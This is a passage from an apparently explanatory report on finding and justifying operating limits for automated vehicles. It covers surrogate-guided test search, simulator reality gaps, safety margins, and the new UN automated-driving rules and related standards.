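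Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, stop the search when the surrogate predicts well enough. In their scenario, another car cuts in ahead of the test car, and the search varies the gap, the other car's speed and the duration of its lane change. The software divides the space of these three variables into equal cells and sets aside one run from each cell that has any. It trains a copy of the surrogate on the remaining runs and tests it on those set aside. The search ends when the set-aside runs cover at least 80% of the cells and the prediction score, which gives extra weight to finding hazards, is at least 0.9 out of 1.

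The search stopped after 2,750 runs. The surrogate's score had just reached 0.9 on a full grid of 27,000 settings that Wu and colleagues had also run, so the stopping rule worked here with about a tenth of the runs. The prediction score alone would have ended the search too soon. It passed 0.9 several times while the score on the full grid was still low, because the search had chosen all the runs and left many parts of the space untested. With six parameters and ten slices of each, the 80% condition would require at least 800,000 runs.

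### Jagged boundaries and missed islands

Surrogates generally assume that similar settings give similar results, which is reasonable when predicting a stopping distance but not a decision. For example, a smooth curve fitted to the yield-sign results could miss the narrow range of settings in which Apollo crashes.

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) studies this problem for simulations in general. It notes that Gaussian processes tend to smooth out sudden jumps and so misplace the boundary. Its method instead models only whether each run passes or fails, and spreads new runs along the whole estimated boundary.

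Betti and colleagues also compared simpler ways of choosing runs, repeating each test 200 times. Always choosing the settings nearest the estimated boundary worked when the true boundary curved gently. On more winding boundaries, this method missed entire stretches, and the largest gap between the true and estimated boundaries was bigger than with random sampling. A standard accuracy score only partly reflected this problem, because a map that wrongly approves a notch filling 1% of the space can still be 99% accurate, even though a robot working in that notch fails every time. For the most winding boundary, random sampling was the best method at first, so they suggest starting with a larger random sample when the tester expects a complicated shape.

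Islands of failure inside a safe region are even harder to find. Suppose the robot arm fails in a region that covers a tenth of the range of each of the five continuous parameters. With one parameter, testing ten evenly spaced levels would find it. With five, the region fills one part in 100,000 of the space, and Kim's 10,000 first-stage runs would miss it about 90% of the time. The second stage makes such a region even harder to find, because it leaves out ranges where the arm usually succeeds.

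Guided searches can find tiny hazardous regions if the risk rises gradually towards them. In a four-parameter test function, hazards filled about 4 parts in 100,000 of the space. Wu and colleagues' search mapped them well with 30,000 runs, whereas the same number of random samples would be expected to hit a hazard about once. But the function was made of smooth hills, which gave the search a slope to follow, and an isolated hazard with abrupt edges would not.

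Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, reserve a fixed share of the runs for random sampling and choose the rest where the surrogate predicts failure. They point out that the random runs will eventually reach every failure, whatever the surrogate predicts, but this can take a very long time. If a tenth of the runs are random and an island accounts for one in 100,000 random runs, random sampling will hit it about once per million runs in total.

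### Checking the map with fresh runs

Kim fitted the risk model to all 20,000 Franka runs, which left none to test it on. Holding some out at random would have helped, but the search sampled some settings more than others, and the held-out runs would have had the same bias. A fair test needs new runs at settings drawn at random from the region marked safe on the map.

That test is quick, because the usual 299 runs without a failure are enough to put an upper limit of 1% on the region's average failure rate, however many parameters there are and however wrong the map is elsewhere. For Kim's arm, those runs take about eight minutes. The region inside Kim's proposed limits would probably fail early in the test.

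A tester can also use the map's predicted risk as the severity scale of a stepped test. The first level contains only the settings with a predicted failure rate below 0.1%, the next those below 0.2%, and so on up to 1% or more. At each level, the tester draws 299 fresh settings from that level's whole region and stops at the first failure. Because the map fixes the order of the levels before these runs begin, the chance of approving any bad region stays at 5%. A poor map usually just ends the test early. The result is still an average over the approved region, so an island of failures that fills less than 1% of it can remain.

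## From a simulated limit to a safety claim

Fresh runs can confirm that a limit holds inside the simulator. A developer who writes "the vehicle is safe up to this noise level" is making a claim about real roads, and the safety case for it has to establish five more things:

1. The test's criterion reflects the harm that matters.
2. The tested scenes represent the whole ODD.
3. The simulator matches the real vehicle near the limit.
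4. The vehicle can measure the noise level while it drives.
5. It slows down or stops before the noise reaches the limit.

If any of these is false, the claim fails, however many runs the test completed without a failure. The braking car illustrates this, although its stressor is delay instead of noise. The car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its criterion is a collision probability of at most 1%. The best result its test could give was a last pass at a delay of 0.4 s.

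### The harm and the scenes

The 1% is a risk per encounter. If 10,000 such cars each met an obstacle once a month, with delays right at the boundary, they would have about 100 collisions a month. Under the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Suppose human drivers hit the obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. To match them, the car's boundary has to move from 0.48 s to 0.28 s, and each level needs about 30,000 clean runs instead of 299.

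The car also approached at 72 km/h in every test run. At 90 km/h it needs 52 metres to stop but detects the obstacle at 50 metres on average, so it would crash about three times in four even with no delay. If the ODD includes roads where the car drives at 90 km/h, the 0.4 s limit does not hold on those roads. A limit found for one manoeuvre may also not hold for another, as with the driving software that coped with lost frames while following but not while overtaking.

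### A wrong simulator and more runs

Suppose the simulated car can brake at 6 m/s², but the real car, on worn tyres, can brake at only 5.5. The real car needs 36.4 metres to stop instead of 33.3. At a delay of 0.4 s, the simulated collision probability is 0.19% and the real one is 3.0%, three times the limit. The real boundary is a delay of 0.33 s.

The error in the estimated risk has two parts:

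$$\hat{p} - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat{p} - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})$$

More runs reduce the sampling error. A million runs at 0.4 s would estimate the simulated risk to within about 0.01 percentage points, but the modelling error would still be 2.8 points. The 95% confidence behind a pass therefore applies only to the simulated car.

Checking the simulator against ordinary driving might not reveal the problem. The simulated and real cars behave alike in a gentle stop at 3 m/s², because neither is near the limit of its brakes. Counting collisions doesn't help much either. At a delay of 0.1 s, the simulated car crashes once in 2 million encounters and the real one once in 19,000, so a thousand encounters would probably end without a collision in either case. The difference matters when the car has to brake hard after a long delay, which is where the boundary lies.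 Twenty hard stops on a test track would reveal the difference. If individual stops vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², their average gives the real braking rate to within about 0.14 m/s².

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of such differences, selected from 4,195 publications. Two members of the team also worked on the Volkswagen tests. The review describes two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. If driving is easier in the simulator than in reality, the results give false confidence, as with the brakes, and the limit found by a stepped test is too high. The simulator can also give false alarms, which make the limit too low and lead engineers to spend time on failures the real car doesn't have.

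Most of the studies (76%) aim to reduce the gap, and 94% report some measurement or validation. But only 61, about a quarter, combine measures from different families, such as the realism of sensor data, the behaviour of the driving system, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. If a study shows only that simulated images resemble real ones, we still don't know whether the car would steer the same way. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even the broader sets of measures don't establish which differences change a test's verdict. A developer needs to know this before relying on a limit. Their review covers what researchers have measured, so it doesn't estimate how often simulated verdicts are wrong.

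The review also divides a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its driving software. Which of them should be real depends on the claim. Yuan and Kurdahi's tests on a real in-car computer are good evidence about timing, but they would be weak evidence for a limit on camera noise because the images came from CARLA. In the Volkswagen tests, the car and the street were real but the snow was artificial, so the results show how the car responds to that artificial snow and don't show whether a snowstorm looks like it. Lambertenghi and colleagues rightly avoid assuming that more physical components always mean stronger evidence.

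Running the same stepped test in a second simulator is a further check that takes little extra work. Any tester who saw the conflicting results for snow and contrast in Udacity and Donkey Car would have had reason not to quote one limit for both simulators. Agreement would be less informative, because two simulators can share a flaw. For example, both might generate new sensor errors at every time step, when a real sensor's errors last for seconds.

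### Measuring the level and choosing a margin

A limit can guide a vehicle only if the vehicle can estimate how close it is to that limit. Delay is fairly easy to measure, because the software can compare the time of a reading with the time it acts on it. Camera noise is harder to measure, because fine detail such as gravel looks much like noise. Zongo and Wei's drones couldn't measure the true size of their position errors in flight. No instrument measures "level 3 fog", so someone has to convert that level into metres of visibility before it can become an operating rule.

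The vehicle also needs time to respond. One way to set the level at which it should start to slow down is

$$s_{\text{act}} = s_{\text{pass}} - e - r\,t$$

where *s*<sub>pass</sub> is the last level passed, *e* is the largest measurement error, *r* is the fastest rate at which the severity can rise, and *t* is the time the vehicle needs to reach a safe state. Simple addition is cautious, because it allows for the worst measurement error and the fastest rise happening together.

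The formula has no separate term for the simulator's errors, but the tester can account for them by repeating the test with pessimistic settings. With braking at 5.5 m/s², the last delay at which the car passes is 0.3 s at best. Suppose the car measures its delay to within 0.02 s, the delay can grow by 0.01 s every second, and slowing down takes 5 seconds. The car should then start slowing down at a measured delay of 0.3 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.23 s.

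That margin puts about 27% of encounters outside the 0.23 s limit, given the service delays assumed earlier, which average 0.2 s. The developer could recover some of the range by measuring the brakes better, but driving more slowly recovers far more. At 54 km/h, even with the weaker brakes, the collision risk stays below 1% until the delay reaches 1.5 s.

The European Commission rules allow a vehicle to temporarily lower its maximum speed as one strategy for when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. A developer can also build a low speed into the ODD from the start. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h.

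A fixed margin, such as 20%, would be simpler, but it doesn't account for how sharply a system fails. Weng and Yun's network went from mostly working to mostly failing between delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, so a small error in the measured delay could matter a great deal. A percentage margin also has no meaning on a scale that only ranks stress levels, where a limit of level 4 can't be lowered by 20%.

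A margin doesn't help if the severity jumps past the limit. A splash of mud can take a camera from clean to useless between two frames, and the vehicle then has to stop when it is already past its limit. Sudden jumps therefore need a separate stepped test, which checks whether the vehicle can reach a safe stop from each level beyond the boundary. Stopping can be dangerous in places such as a fast lane or just after a bend, so the test needs to include such scenes.

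Regulators haven't settled how to set margins for simulated tests either. At a recent workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in UN vehicle rules, participants listed "uncertainties and safety margins" among the open issues, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these rules.

### Checking the claim in service

Once the vehicle is on the road, its measurements can test the claim. If a fleet records its delay at every encounter, the developer can learn how often each severity occurs and what happens when it does, neither of which the simulator could provide.

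Near misses are especially useful because they would show the developer the discrepancy between the simulator and the real car long before collisions became common. At a delay of 0.2 s, the simulator with the stronger brakes predicts that the car will stop within 5 metres of the obstacle, or hit it, in about 5 of every 1,000 encounters. The real car with the weaker brakes would do so in about 61, even though it would crash in less than one.

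Service data can't check everything, though. If the car always slows down at a measured 0.23 s, the fleet collects almost no data at full speed between 0.23 s and the simulated limit, so that part of the claim still rests on the simulator and the track tests.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked for similar records in its comments on the new UN rules. It wants crash reports to include whether the system was outside its ODD and how many miles were driven with the system engaged, because crash counts can't support a judgement about safety without mileage to compare them with. A more detailed record, with miles at each severity level, would show whether a vehicle with few crashes drives well in heavy fog or has hardly driven in it.

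### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two agreements on vehicle rules.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It is not yet in force, and in a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will then be adopted and take effect immediately. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to an agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulation has no direct legal force. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country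 is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

Both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer does this through a safety case and a safety management system, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews, according to the legal blog post Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Neither text sets a fixed list of tests. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring.

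So neither text prescribes a noise level that a vehicle must survive, or a procedure for finding the level at which it fails. Regulation No. 185 does require the safety case to explain how the choice of scenarios gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", according to a paragraph quoted in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software. The manufacturer must state the metrics and targets it used to decide what is reasonable.

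The manufacturer chooses the ODD boundary, so it need not match the severity boundary, which depends on how the system behaves. If a car's ODD ends at 150 metres of visibility, the car can pass thorough tests at 150 metres without the manufacturer learning whether it would fail at 140 or at 40. A stepped test measures the margin between the two boundaries, which makes it useful evidence for a safety case even though the regulation doesn't require it.

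Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Under a European Commission proposal to explain this part of the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. They may be virtual, but should then stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. An assessor who wants to repeat a stepped test outside the ODD may therefore find that the manufacturer validated its simulator only for conditions inside the ODD.

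### What the standards add

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published in November 2026, covers a simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. A manufacturer can use the qualification to support its evidence under Regulation No. 185, but still has to meet the regulation's requirements. For a severity limit, it matters most which conditions the qualification covers, because a simulator that reproduces clear motorway driving well may poorly reproduce the fog density at which the car fails.

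ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard suggests that developers of highly automated cars start from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and derive a performance target for each component, but it is vague about how. Such a target could include a severity limit, such as the amount of noise at which a camera must still detect pedestrians. UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the whole safety case. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise both standards for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions instead of its effect on the traffic around it. Neither paper mentions a requirement in either standard to find the severity at which a system fails.

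### Which collisions count

The new UN rules leave the "competent and careful" driver largely undefined. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. It does not presume that any one approach is better than the others. Consumer Reports objects that comparing a system with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria.

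UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane keeping, provides an example of an objective version. Its guidance includes a model of a careful driver for situations such as another car cutting in. Once the other car has moved noticeably sideways, the model driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking, and a further 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). Any collision this driver would avoid counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the model driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision, so a collision is preventable if the other car cuts in 25 metres ahead but not if it cuts in 15 metres ahead.

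This is the closest any of these rules comes to a boundary that a tester could calculate. It divides combinations of gap and speed into preventable and unpreventable cases, so it measures the difficulty of the traffic rather than the quality of the system's sensing.

The braking car's boundary depends heavily on the choice of criterion. Under the 1% rule, it was a delay of 0.48 s. To apply the model driver instead, suppose the obstacle comes into view only at the distance where the car detects it, about 50 metres. The model driver needs 55 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so most collisions would count as unpreventable. As long as the car's delay is below about 1.09 s, it can stop whenever the model driver could have. At a delay of 1.0 s, it would hit the obstacle in 87% of encounters, and all of those collisions would count as unpreventable.

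The model driver is a reasonable way to avoid blaming a system for collisions that nobody could prevent. But it takes the approach speed as given, and a careful person who can see only 50 metres ahead would not drive at 72 km/h. If the model driver never slows down as the test increases the fog in steps, the tester would class collisions caused by the system's excessive speed as unpreventable. The model driver needs to choose its speed as well as when to brake.

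### Certifying how a vehicle behaves

Liu and colleagues want an outside body to test how automated vehicles behave in traffic. They propose two tests that don't need access to the vehicle's software. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It takes the vehicle through known situations, such as following and cut-ins, at several levels of risk, and records whether it crashes. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic modelled on real driving, makes dangerous events more common, and uses importance sampling to correct the crash rate for this.

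The graded risk levels are a little like a stepped severity test, but the difficulty comes from other road users. The proposal also concerns vehicles whose systems are working properly, so passing would be little evidence of how a car would perform with a noisy camera or late data. A sensor limit and a behavioural test cover different risks, and a safety case could use both.

Liu and colleagues also cite a study that gives reason to doubt the value of searching for limits. It found that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer who tested only at the extremes would leave out the conditions in which most of these crashes happened. But most driving also happens in ordinary conditions. If unusual conditions made up 2% of the driving and 10% of the crashes, each mile in them would be more than five times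 as dangerous as an ordinary mile. The 90% figure is a good argument for testing thoroughly at mild levels, which a stepped test does only if its criterion is strict enough to catch ordinary failures.

### The dispute over guarantees

The best argument for boundary evidence is that someone else can check it. An assessor can test the claim that "at most 1% of encounters end in a collision at a delay of 0.3 s and a speed of 72 km/h" by drawing 299 fresh scenes, running them and seeing whether the car crashes, whereas "our system handles fog safely" is hard to refute. Consumer Reports worries that without independent assessment, safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations". A stated limit makes that assessment easier, provided the assessor can use the simulator and question the noise model, the scenes and the criterion. Even a precise limit is still self-attestation if the manufacturer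 chooses all of these and nobody repeats the test.

Sceptics reply that whole-vehicle tests can't establish the very low crash rates a safety claim needs. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for the position of a company that builds the car first and then needs a large fleet and many years of driving to prove it safe. They recommend building redundancy into the car and testing its parts.

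In their example, a car with three sensors brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car fails to react is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

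The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose each sensor never misses a pedestrian in clear air but misses one in ten in thick fog, and 1% of encounters happen in thick fog. Each sensor then misses about one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, much as in their data. But two or more sensors fail together in 2.8 of every 10,000 encounters, about 25 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would contain only about ten in fog, too few to reveal this. Increasing the fog in steps with all three sensors running would show where they begin to fail together. Boundary tests can't establish a very low crash rate themselves, but they are a good way to check the independence assumption behind the component argument.

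Another objection is that approval leaves the public exposed to the remaining uncertainty. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, studied the EU's 2022 rules and concludes that they leave the risks unresolved at approval, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles reach the road, which makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. The new UN rules also depend on monitoring after approval, so much of this criticism applies to them too.

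Near-miss monitoring on the braking car is open to the same objection. It could reveal the weak brakes before many people were hurt, but only because people were in front of the car when it stopped too close. Measuring the brakes on a test track would have found the same error without putting anyone in front of the car. That is a reason to use road monitoring for conditions the developer can't produce on a track, such as the real mix of fog, traffic and worn parts. The developer can also commit in advance to lowering the limit or withdrawing the vehicles after a set number of near misses. Without such a rule, it can explain away each bad month, much as a tester can keep retrying a failed level until it passes.
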